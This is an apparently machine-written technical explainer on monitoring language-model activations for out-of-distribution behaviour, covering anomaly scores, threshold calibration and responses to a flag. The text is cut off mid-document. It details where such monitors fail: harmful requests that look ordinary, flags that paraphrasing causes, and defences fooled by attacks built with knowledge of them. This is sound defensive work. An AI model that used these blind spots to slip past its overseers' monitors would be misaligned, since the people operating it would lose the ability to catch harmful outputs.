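# Monitoring or intervening when a language model's activations look out-of-distribution

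## What an out-of-distribution activation is and what can be done about one

A large language model produces text through a long series of calculations. Activation monitoring means inspecting the intermediate results, called activations, while the model runs. One form of it compares them with the activations the same model produces on text the operator considers ordinary. Activations unlike the ordinary ones are out-of-distribution (OOD). An operator who finds one can record it, stop the response, or alter the computation before it continues.

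### Where an activation comes from

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta). It then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes one token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), introduced the idea. In what follows, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

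The model first processes the whole prompt, then writes the response one token at a time, running all its layers again for each new token. This produces an activation at every layer for every token in the prompt and response. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to recover a model's instructions from its activations, keeps only the activations from the response. A monitor that also covers the prompt can flag a strange request before the model starts responding. Within each pass, the activation at a middle layer exists before the model chooses the next token, so a fast enough check can react before that choice.

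Reading the vector adds almost no delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a pass of about 26 milliseconds when the model served a single request, and 0.067% when it served eight at once. Those figures exclude the scoring that follows. Activation monitors already run in commercial services, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes some for Google's models. Those monitors are probes, which are small classifiers that learn to recognise harm from labelled examples. An OOD score needs no harmful examples, so it doesn't measure harm.

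Operators need to save the response text and its scores when a flag is raised, because regenerating the response from the stored prompt may produce different text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) ran three open models in a common 16-bit number format and changed only how many requests the hardware processed together. The first generated token differed in 2.1% of cases, and the twentieth differed in 25% of the paired runs.

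### The reference set

An activation is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a reference set, which is a collection of activations that the operator records on text accepted as ordinary, using the same model and layer that will be monitored. This set alone defines "in-distribution". In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), OOD means different from the deployment reference, not absent from the model's pretraining data. A recipe in French is ordinary compared with a sample of the web but may be OOD compared with the logs of an English-language tax adviser, even though the model was trained on many French recipes.

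Published reference sets differ widely in size and content. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected activations from the residual stream at the middle layer over one billion tokens of web text. It kept every token position except the marker that opens each document, because the marker is always the same and nothing precedes it, so its activation carries no information about the text. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used safe conversations between users and an assistant. Saghir used only 200 to 250 examples per task, which was feasible because he first reduced each text to nine summary numbers.

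For a chat service, the conversational set looks like the better starting point. Web pages contain no turns between user and assistant, so a monitor trained only on web pages may well flag every conversation because of its format. Anything the operator leaves out of the set can cause false alarms, and the monitor will treat any misconduct included by mistake as normal.

### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

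An anomaly score turns the comparison into one number that grows as the activation becomes less like the reference set. The most common choice in work on language models is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new activation and μ is the mean of the reference activations. Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activations varies and which numbers vary together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.

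A case with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows what the formula does. Let μ = (3, 1), and let Σ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so that the two numbers tend to rise together. The inverse then has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Suppose the model produces h = (5, 0):

- The difference from the mean is (2, −1).
- Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by this difference gives (3, −4).
- Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−4) = 10.

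The activation (5, 2) is as far from the mean in straight-line distance, but its difference from the mean, (2, 1), follows the usual pattern of both numbers rising together, so its score is only 2. If the reference activations follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, about 37% of them score above 2 and about 0.7% above 10.

The average squared score over the reference set equals the number of entries in the activation vector, so an unremarkable activation in Llama 8B has a squared score of around 4,096, or an unsquared score of around 64. Feng and colleagues report typical unsquared scores of 50 to 100. To interpret a raw score, the operator needs to compare it with the scores of ordinary text.

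Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with too few reference activations it has no inverse. Saghir uses a standard fix, adding a small constant (0.001) along the diagonal before inverting.

Studies sometimes apply the same distance formula to different things. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for requests to language models, averages the vectors of all input tokens and scores the average. It measures the distance to two reference means, one for known safe requests and one for known unsafe requests, and uses the smaller distance so that a familiar type of harmful request does not count as OOD. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which studies models that control robots, measures the distance at each token position and takes the largest. Averaging can hide a single strange token that taking the maximum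 would reveal, and a threshold set for one version is meaningless for the other.

Reconstruction error is the second score. It requires a network g that has learned to reproduce ordinary activations after squeezing them through some bottleneck:

r(h) = ‖h − g(h)‖

The double bars denote the length of the leftover vector. The method assumes that g has learned only the patterns in ordinary activations and will rebuild anything else badly. For language models, g is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trains a separate SAE for every layer, so an operator who wants to watch several layers may have to train several SAEs. The SAE's reconstruction could also be used to replace a flagged activation.

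In the two-number example, the simplest possible g keeps the component along the direction in which the reference activations vary most and drops the rest. It rebuilds (5, 2) with an error of 0.20 and (5, 0) with an error of 1.90, which agrees with the Mahalanobis ordering. But an activation that differs from the mean only along that main direction has zero error however far away it is, while its Mahalanobis score keeps growing with distance. Another weakness is that the plain length ‖·‖ treats every direction of the leftover vector alike. *MaRS* (2026) found that OOD medical images deviated most persistently in directions where ordinary images leave hardly any error. These deviations are small in absolute terms, so larger errors in other directions can easily hide them in the sum. *MaRS* therefore computes a Mahalanobis distance on the leftover vector.

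The third score does without a mean or a learned network. It asks how close the nearest ordinary examples are. In the version that *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proposed for image classifiers, the monitor scales every vector to length one, z = h / ‖h‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest reference vector:

d(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd example in the reference set can make its whole neighbourhood look normal, and a larger k guards against that. The method can handle a reference set that falls into several separate clumps (code, small talk, legal text), whereas one mean and one covariance matrix describe a single cloud whose centre may lie in the empty space between those clumps. However, the monitor must store the reference activations and search them for every token, and one million activations of 4,096 numbers take up about 8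 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Scaling activations to length one also discards their magnitude, so the method misses a vector that points in an ordinary direction but has ten times the ordinary magnitude.

The choice of formula may matter less than these differences suggest. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many scores on models they had trained to answer some questions by a faulty rule. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and a neighbour-based score on the same activations correlated at 0.97, and data that was easy for one method was usually easy for the others. No detector worked for all their models and tasks. If a model's activations do not differ between normal and bad cases, a more sophisticated distance formula is unlikely to help much.

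### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

None of the three formulas contains a term for harm. The mismatch runs in both directions.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can flag harmless requests because they are in a language that the reference set lacks. Feng and colleagues combined a Mahalanobis score with a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and set the threshold so that the pair flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. When they machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, the pair flagged 98.4% of them. The guard model alone flagged none, so the flags were all due to the OOD score. The score was right in a narrow sense, since Swahili was unlike anything in the reference set. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the set reduced the rate to 7.6%, so the problem is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it, but an operator does not know in advance which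 harmless groups of users are missing.

A user might ask for a warm, well-written letter to persuade an elderly aunt to hand over her bank details. The model has seen thousands of warm letters to aunts, and the wording need not be unusual. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted the activations of their guard model. Replies that flattered the user extremely, or tried to control what the user did, lay close to the line along which ordinary conversations fall, and the OOD score added comparatively little for these replies. Their explanation is that a model can collapse distinctions that did not matter in its training data.

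An anomaly score can even tend to rank harmful text as less anomalous than ordinary text. Saghir tested whether hateful tweets score as more anomalous than other tweets of similar length, using a Mahalanobis-type distance on his nine summary numbers. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 0.444, where chance is 0.5. A simple classifier with access to labels reached 0.644 on the same nine numbers, so they contained information about which tweets were hateful, but the distance didn't capture it correctly.

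Saghir traces the reversal to a property of averages. A group's mean squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of the group's own centre plus the spread of its members around that centre. In the two-number example, ordinary activations are centred on the reference mean with a spread of 2, for a total of 2. A harmful group with its centre at squared distance 1 and a spread of 0.5 has a total of 1.5, so its members look more normal on average than ordinary activations do, even though its centre is farther out. The hateful tweets resembled one another closely enough to cause the reversal.

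The evidence is thin in places because it comes from one independent researcher and mostly from a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The same test gave a statistically inconclusive 0.457 on toxic chat messages, while spam came out in the intended order, at 0.742. So the reversal doesn't always happen, but it is worth testing for. Saghir's check on text length is also worth copying. One published score separated spam from normal messages at 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when he compared messages of similar length, so most of the apparent detection was due to a difference in length.

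### What an operator can do about a flag

An activation whose score exceeds a threshold is called a flag. An alarm is a decision, based on one or more flags, that the whole response needs a reaction. There are three possible reactions, which differ in how soon the operator has to decide and what can still be changed by then.

Logging, or monitor-only mode, leaves the response unchanged. The operator stores the flag with the text and reviews it later, so logging can't stop dangerous advice from reaching a user. But a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time, and the scoring can lag behind generation by seconds or hours. Logging also provides examples of the monitor's mistakes, which operators need for the other reactions. The Swahili repair depended on someone reading flagged conversations and finding them harmless.

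Halting ends the generation, after which the system may show a refusal message or try again. It can't remove text the user has already seen, but the service can delay showing text briefly so that there is time to halt first. Halting is more limited for agents, which are models that operate software on a user's behalf, because it can't undo actions they have already taken, such as sending an e-mail. If the alarm is false, the user loses an answer that was fine.

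Substitution replaces the flagged activation with one closer to the reference set during the forward pass, and the model then continues. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained a model that moves distorted activations back towards ordinary ones. The check has to finish before the next layer runs, which leaves far less time than halting does. Substitution doesn't change earlier tokens, or the results that layers below the point of substitution have already stored for the current token, which later tokens will still use through attention. It is attractive because the user sees no interruption, but that also makes it dangerous, since a bad substitution leaves a fluent answer with no sign that an activation was replaced. In the case of the letter to the aunt, there would be nothing to replace. Even when there is, making an activation more ordinary doesn't necessarily make the answer more honest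 or harmless.

Halting and substitution are both forms of intervention mode, in which a flag or an alarm changes the output. Either can be combined with logging, which matters more with substitution because the original activation is lost unless the monitor saves it first.

### Where the ideas come from

Monitoring and repair both predate today's language models. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) described a monitor for image classifiers, with self-driving cars in mind. For each class, they recorded which neurons in a late layer were on and which were off whenever the network classified a training image correctly. In operation, the monitor warned if the new on/off pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons. On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of two neurons, it flagged 0.6%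 of the test images. The network had misclassified 31.66% of these, compared with 1.19% of all test images. With no tolerance, it flagged 7.66%, of which 10.70% were errors. Raising the tolerance made each flag more likely to be a real error but let more errors through unflagged, and later monitors face the same trade-off. They also suggested that more frequent warnings indicate to developers that the incoming data has shifted, so warnings can be useful even if they are only logged. Successors replaced the on/off patterns with numerical bounds, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes one that counts the neurons outside their usual range.

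The split between rejecting and repairing appears a year earlier in *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which defends image classifiers against adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier errs. It works on the image itself, not on activations. A detector measures the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal images and rejects the image if the error is too large. A reformer runs every other image through an autoencoder, which moves it towards normal data, and passes the result to the classifier. The detector rejects the more heavily altered images, and the reformer can usually repair the rest.

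The reformer also processes clean images, which lowered accuracy on them from 99.4% to 99.1% for handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% for CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. Meng and Chen called the second loss small, but that understates its importance for a system whose inputs are nearly all clean. They also reported that every attack image they generated using knowledge of the defence fooled the reformer. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) recounts that even attackers unaware of the defence later did better by using a different type of distortion.

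*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) applies the correction inside the network. Sun, Guo and Li found that unfamiliar images drive a few neurons to unusually high values, so they capped every value in the second-to-last layer at the level that 90% of ordinary values stay below. The cap was meant to improve the detection of unfamiliar images rather than the network's answers, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 75.08% to 73.75%. They pointed out that the system can avoid this loss by going back to the original activation once the detector has judged an input ordinary.

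### A service to calculate with

Error rates are hard to judge without knowing the volume of traffic. Suppose a chat service sends 1,000,000 responses a day, each 500 tokens long, and 1 response in 1,000 is bad, meaning that a careful reviewer who saw the full conversation would have blocked it. All three figures are hypothetical, and the last is the least certain because real operators seldom know it.

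That makes 1,000 bad responses a day and 999,000 acceptable ones. A monitor that reads one layer at every generated token computes 500 million scores a day. Of these, 500,000 come from bad responses, and many of those will be ordinary because bad responses also contain greetings, commas and connecting words. The other 499.5 million come from acceptable responses.

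## Setting the threshold for a single flag

A threshold that flags 1% of the 499.5 million scores from acceptable responses produces about 5 million false flags a day, while one that flags 0.001% produces about 5,000. An operator can set the threshold without any examples of bad responses.

### Three splits of ordinary text

The standard procedure divides the ordinary text into three parts, or splits, with no conversation in more than one of them.

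1. The operator fits the score on the first split. For the Mahalanobis distance, this means estimating the mean and the covariance matrix.
2. The operator scores the second split, which serves for calibration, and sets the threshold τ at the (1 − q) quantile of those scores, where q is the target false-positive rate. With q = 1% and 2,000 scores, roughly 20 scores lie above τ.
3. The operator counts how much of the third split exceeds τ and compares this realised rate with q.

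*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) applies the first two steps to image classifiers. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies all three to requests sent to language models, using 70% of the ordinary requests for fitting, 10% for the threshold and 20% for the check. Its system scores the last token of each request to turn away those outside a service's scope, such as a medical question to a shop's assistant. With each of five scores, the thresholds flagged 5% to 6% of new sentences from the same collection as the calibration data.

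The threshold needs a second split because the mean and covariance matrix are fitted to the first, which makes the first split's examples score too low. Suppose that activations are Gaussian vectors of 4,096 numbers and the first split holds 20,000 independent ones. Their average squared score is 4,096, while new activations from the same source average about 5,150. Squared scores vary by only about 100 around these averages, so a threshold set on the first split would flag nearly every ordinary activation.

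The second split usually contains some bad responses. In the hypothetical service, where 1 response in 1,000 is bad, 2,000 unreviewed responses contain about two bad ones. At q = 1%, both could have scores in the top 20 and raise the threshold slightly. At q = 0.1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, so if the two bad responses score highest, the threshold is the score of one of them. It is therefore worth reading the few dozen highest-scoring calibration examples and removing only the bad ones, because removing those that are merely odd lowers the threshold and raises the false-positive rate.

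### How far the real rate can exceed the target

The guarantees for this procedure assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and future ordinary examples is equally likely. Random samples from unchanging traffic meet this condition. A new ordinary example then exceeds τ with probability at most q + 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the second split. For n = 2,000, the 1/(n + 1) term is about 0.05 percentage points.

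That bound is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out, a company usually has only one, and an unlucky set gives too many false positives for as long as it stays in use. The company needs a bound that holds for most individual sets. One option, which Yu uses, is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

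false-positive rate ≤ q + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, log(40) is 3.69, dividing by 4,000 gives 0.00092, and the square root is 0.030. With q = 1%, the operator can be 95% confident that the real rate is below about 4.0%. With n = 100,000 the limit falls to about 1.4%.

These limits are much looser than they need to be. The DKW inequality covers every possible threshold and allows the same margin everywhere, although the proportion of scores above a threshold fluctuates far less in the tail than near the middle. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives an exact calculation for one threshold chosen in advance. With n = 2,000 and q = 1%, the rule leaves 19 calibration scores above τ. The real rate can exceed 1.4% only if 19 or fewer of the 2,000 scores landed in the top 1.4% of the distribution, where about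 28 are expected. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is about 5%, so 1.4% is the 95% limit.

The table compares the two limits at 95% confidence.

| Calibration examples (n) | Target (q) | DKW limit | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.4% | 1.05% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.53% | 0.12% |

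The DKW limit is close to useless for strict targets when n, the number of calibration scores, is small, since 3.1% is 31 times a target of 0.1%. The exact limit depends mostly on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. According to Bates and colleagues, the relative spread of the real rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nq), where q is the target rate. The spread is about 22% with 20 scores above the threshold and 3% with 1,000. A target ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many calibration examples for the same relative accuracy.

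Measuring the flag rate on the third split adds sampling noise. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), a statistical paper that does not concern language models, notes that the observed rate follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration split and the third split. With 2,000 examples in each split and q = 1%, the standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points, so an observed rate of 0.5% or 1.5% does not indicate a mistake.

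The operator can estimate the real rate from the third split with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If 20 of 2,000 examples exceed τ, the interval's one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.45%. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that such intervals suit this purpose better than the guarantees attached to the calibration step, which several safety studies of control systems had misread. They also insist on fixing the target and the tolerated rate before looking at the calibration data. An operator who tries several values of q and keeps the one that gives the best result loses the exact guarantee.

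### Why tokens from one response do not count as separate examples

The limits for a single calibration set require independent examples, as Bates and colleagues note, and exchangeability alone is not enough. Tokens from one response are not independent, because they share a topic and a language, and attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. If one token in an answer about Byzantine coins looks unfamiliar, many of the others probably will too. Using n = 500,000 in these formulas for a thousand responses of 500 tokens each would therefore overstate the number of independent examples.

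The standard correction for such clusters in survey statistics is to divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same cluster. If flags on two tokens of the same response had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the 500,000 tokens would count as about 9,800 independent ones. Doubling the length of every response would raise that only to about 9,900. The quantile over all tokens is still a reasonable estimate, but an error limit calculated as if the tokens were independent would be far too narrow.

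The operator can avoid the problem by keeping one number per response, its highest score:

M = max s(hₜ), over all tokens t in the response

The threshold is then the (1 − q) quantile of M over n calibration responses. Responses to different users are close to independent, so the formulas apply with n as the number of responses, and q becomes the false-positive rate per response. Including several replies from one conversation would reintroduce dependence, but a random sample from a busy service rarely contains two replies from the same conversation.

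This threshold is much higher than one calibrated per token. A threshold that flags 1% of tokens produces an average of five flags per acceptable 500-token response. If tokens were independent, flagging only 1% of such responses would require a per-token rate of about 0.002%. Calibrating on the maximum assumes that one flagged token is enough to flag the whole response. Any other rule for combining flags needs its own calibration on whole responses.

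Each calibration example is now a full response, so a large n is harder to collect. With 2,000 responses and q = 1%, the exact limit is 1.4%, so the hypothetical service might mark about 14,000 acceptable responses a day instead of the planned 10,000.

### Conformal p-values

The quantile rule has an equivalent form that is useful when a monitor has several scores. A conformal p-value is the rank of a new score among the calibration scores, written as a fraction:

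p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If n = 1,999 and nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 10/2,000 = 0.005. Flagging whenever p ≤ q gives a false-positive rate of at most q on average, under the same assumption of exchangeability. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor needs at least 99 calibration examples to flag anything at q = 1%, and at least 999 at q = 0.1%.

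Raw Mahalanobis distances from two layers have different scales, but their p-values can be compared directly. Combining p-values requires care. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values for different test examples are dependent because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new example looks more anomalous.

Bates and colleagues worked out the consequences for Fisher's method, a common way of pooling p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Each pair of p-values has a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but these correlations add up across many pairs. With three times as many test examples as calibration examples, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly reports outliers 20.5% of the time on average. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error rate is about 72% or higher. An operator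 who pools a day's p-values to decide whether the traffic looks normal would have the same problem. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of false positives among flagged examples, remains valid with conformal p-values.

### Building the margin into the threshold

The calculations so far start with q and then bound the real false-positive rate. Risk control reverses the order. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate and the required confidence, then starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as long as the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate stays within that maximum.

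With 2,000 calibration responses, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the exact binomial calculation allows 12 calibration scores above the threshold. With 13, the chance that the real rate exceeds 1% would be over 6%. The ordinary quantile rule would allow 19, so the guarantee requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer anomalies. With 100,000 responses, the exact calculation allows about 950 scores above the threshold and the quantile rule allows 1,000, so the guarantee has little effect on the threshold or the number of anomalies caught.

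Vovk also gives a simpler version of the method that uses a cruder bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, and subtracts √(log(1/δ) / 2n) from the target. For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, it subtracts 2.7 percentage points, more than the 1% target, so no threshold qualifies. This version needs about 15,000 examples before it can flag anything.

Operators who want to adjust the threshold later without collecting new data need limits that hold for all thresholds at once, such as those from the DKW inequality. Bates and colleagues derived tighter ones for the tail. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, the DKW margin would raise the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.04, while their adjustment raises it to only 0.0046. Their adjustment also raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. This seems acceptable for an operator who wants to be able to move the threshold, but one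 who can commit to a single target in advance does better with the exact calculation.

### A conformal detector tested on language models

In *Polysemantic Dropout* (EMNLP 2025), Gupta, Kaur and colleagues tested the false-alarm guarantee on two medical language models: EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about eye disease, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses social media posts for signs of mental illness. Their detector measures how many neurons can be switched off before the answer changes, rather than how far an activation lies from ordinary ones. It switches off a growing number of a layer's most active neurons, up to 30, and generates the answer again each time, stopping when another model, GPT-4o, judges that the meaning has changed. The fraction of neurons it had to switch off is the "dropout tolerance", and the anomaly score is one minus this fraction. Gupta and colleagues expected answers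 to familiar questions to keep their meaning with more neurons switched off.

The detector computes a conformal p-value at each of three layers (7, 15 and 22) and doubles the average. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10 average 0.05, so the combined value is 0.10. Doubling preserves the false-alarm guarantee however strongly the layers depend on one another. Tripling the smallest p-value, which gives 0.03 here, is equally valid, but the doubled average separated ordinary from unfamiliar questions better in the tests. For EYE-LLaMA on questions about COVID-19, the doubled average had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.67 for the tripled minimum. On general medical exam questions, the doubled average had an AUROC of 0.91. The two results for MentaLLaMA were 0.95 and 0.96.

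Gupta and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate per query at targets from 0 to 50%, in steps of five points. The rate stayed within every target for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded some of the higher ones for MentaLLaMA, which they attribute to calibration data that did not represent the training data well enough. The lowest target above zero was 5%, so the tests provide little evidence about the 1% or 0.1% targets that operators of a busy service would want. The detector also could not score about 3% of EYE-LLaMA's queries, because nothing it switched off changed the answer, and it treated those queries as ordinary. It has to generate many answers for each query, so it can't be used to check every token.

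### Why the guarantees do not limit missed cases

All these guarantees apply only to ordinary examples, because the monitor was calibrated only on those. A monitor that ignored the activations and flagged 1% of responses at random would satisfy them all. Yu says the DKW guarantee does not mean the check will detect the manipulated inputs it is meant to catch.

A score that separates OOD requests from ordinary ones well on average can still miss them at the calibrated threshold. In one test by Li and colleagues, the ordinary requests were posts from internet discussion groups, and the OOD requests were sentence pairs from a test of logical reasoning. A Mahalanobis score ranked the sentence pairs above the posts with an AUROC of 0.84, but at the calibrated threshold it caught none of them. Flagging at random would have caught more. The sentence pairs must have scored above most posts but below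 the few most unusual ones, which determine the threshold. A nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.80 and also caught none. A linear classifier trained on a different kind of OOD text had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but caught 40%.

The same Mahalanobis score caught every example when the texts differed greatly, but it caught 18% of examples when it had to separate some banking questions from others. To know how much a monitor misses, an operator has to collect examples of what it should catch and measure recall at the threshold in use.

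### When the traffic changes

New topics and languages break exchangeability, as the Swahili conversations did in the test by Feng and colleagues, and new wording alone can break it too. Li and colleagues asked a language model to paraphrase 500 ordinary banking questions without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis score flagged 100% of the paraphrases, the nearest-neighbour score 73% and the linear classifier 13%. For a service that supports these questions, all of those flags would be false positives. The rates may be lower when customers reword their own questions, because a machine wrote these paraphrases. But services whose users increasingly let an assistant write their messages could have the same problem.

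An overall rate can also hide uneven treatment of groups the operator already knows about. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women. To fix this, he divides the calibration set into categories and computes each p-value only against examples from the same category. A multilingual service could set a separate threshold for each language this way. Each category then needs enough examples of its own. A threshold at q = 1% requires at least 99, so twenty Swahili conversations would be too few. Vovk also proves that no useful procedure can guarantee the rate exactly for every possible individual input, so the categories must stay fairly broad.

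When a monitor compares a response's highest token score with a threshold, longer responses produce more false positives even if their individual tokens are no more unusual, because more tokens could exceed the threshold. If a threshold flags 1% of normal 500-token responses and tokens are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of normal 2,000-token responses. Dependence between tokens should make the real increase smaller. Separate thresholds for short and long responses solve this if the monitor runs after the response is complete. A monitor that has to react earlier can't use the final length. It can instead divide the response into 500-token blocks, calibrate a threshold for each block on responses that reach it, and allow each of four blocks a quarter of the permitted 1% false-positive rate.

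### When the model changes

A threshold is specific to one version of one model. Operators often quantize a model (store its numbers with fewer bits to save memory) or fine-tune it on new data. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how such updates affect monitors that are left unchanged. The monitors were linear probes trained on labelled examples of harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and requests the model should refuse, so they were not OOD scores. Duan trained them on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at six layers with five training samples each. Twelve kinds of update gave 2,520 comparisons.

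| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. The damage from fine-tuning varied widely between probes. Private-data probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of comparisons, while refusal probes lost that much in only 8%. A small loss in AUROC could come with a larger loss in recall at a strict threshold. For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.117.

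New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still in the activations. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations. In a further test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is a lenient criterion, but many recoveries were nearly complete. The method needs activations from the old model, so an operator should keep a copy of that model or at least save its activations on a fixed set of prompts.

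Even a quantized model that behaves almost identically to the original needs a new check of its OOD threshold. Duan's reassuring results on quantization cover how well the probes ranked examples and how much they caught at a fixed false-positive rate, but not how the false-positive rate changed at an old threshold. If an update adds the same vector to every activation, a linear probe's scores all shift by the same amount. Its AUROC stays the same, but the share of ordinary text above the old threshold may double or fall to zero. For a Mahalanobis score, a constant shift d raises the average by dᵀΣ⁻¹d. In the earlier two-number example, the small shift (1, −1) raises the average ordinary score from 2 to 7.

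### Recalibrating

After a model update, the operator can have the new model respond to the stored calibration prompts and repeat the three steps. If the threshold is based on 2,000 responses of 500 tokens each, the second step requires generating one million tokens, or 0.2% of the hypothetical service's daily output. With 100,000 responses of the same length, it requires 10%.

Traffic can change without notice, so the operator has to watch the share of flagged responses. One way to do this is the sequential test that Li and colleagues use to establish that a stream of requests lies outside a service's scope. The operator picks a baseline rate b that ordinary traffic should not exceed and a higher rate p₁ that would be worrying. A running value E starts at 1. Each flagged response multiplies E by p₁/b, and each unflagged one multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − b). If the chance of a flag never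 exceeds b, the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

It is safer to set b to the upper limit from calibration, which is 1.4% with 2,000 responses and a 1% target, because an unlucky calibration set can push the flag rate above 1% even if traffic hasn't changed. With p₁ = 5%, a flag multiplies E by 3.6 and an unflagged response multiplies it by 0.96. If the real flag rate rises to 5%, E should reach 20 after roughly 100 to 150 responses. In tests by Li and colleagues, streams of ordinary text crossed the limit they used in at most 2% of runs on average. However, they shuffled stored examples, while real traffic arrives in bursts of similar requests.

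The flag rate can rise because new customers are writing in another language or because of an attack. The threshold should be recalibrated for new customers, but recalibrating on recent traffic during an attack would make the attack count as ordinary. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged responses before changing the threshold.

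## Counting flags over a response and deciding when they amount to an alarm

Suppose each token in an acceptable response has a 0.1% chance of a false flag. If flags are independent, a 500-token response has no false flags with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about 39% of acceptable responses contain at least one. In the hypothetical service, an operator who raised an alarm for every response with a flag would get about 393,000 false alarms a day and at most 1,000 true ones. Requiring more flags per alarm quickly reduces the number of false alarms.

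| Flags required | Acceptable responses that trigger an alarm | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 393,000 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 90,000 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 14,300 |
| 4 | 0.17% | 1,700 |

Requiring three flags also misses more bad responses. If 1% of the tokens in a bad response exceed the threshold, the response contains five flags on average and has an 88% chance of reaching three. If only 0.3% exceed it, the chance of reaching three falls to 19%, although 78% of such responses contain at least one.

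### What clustered flags do to these figures

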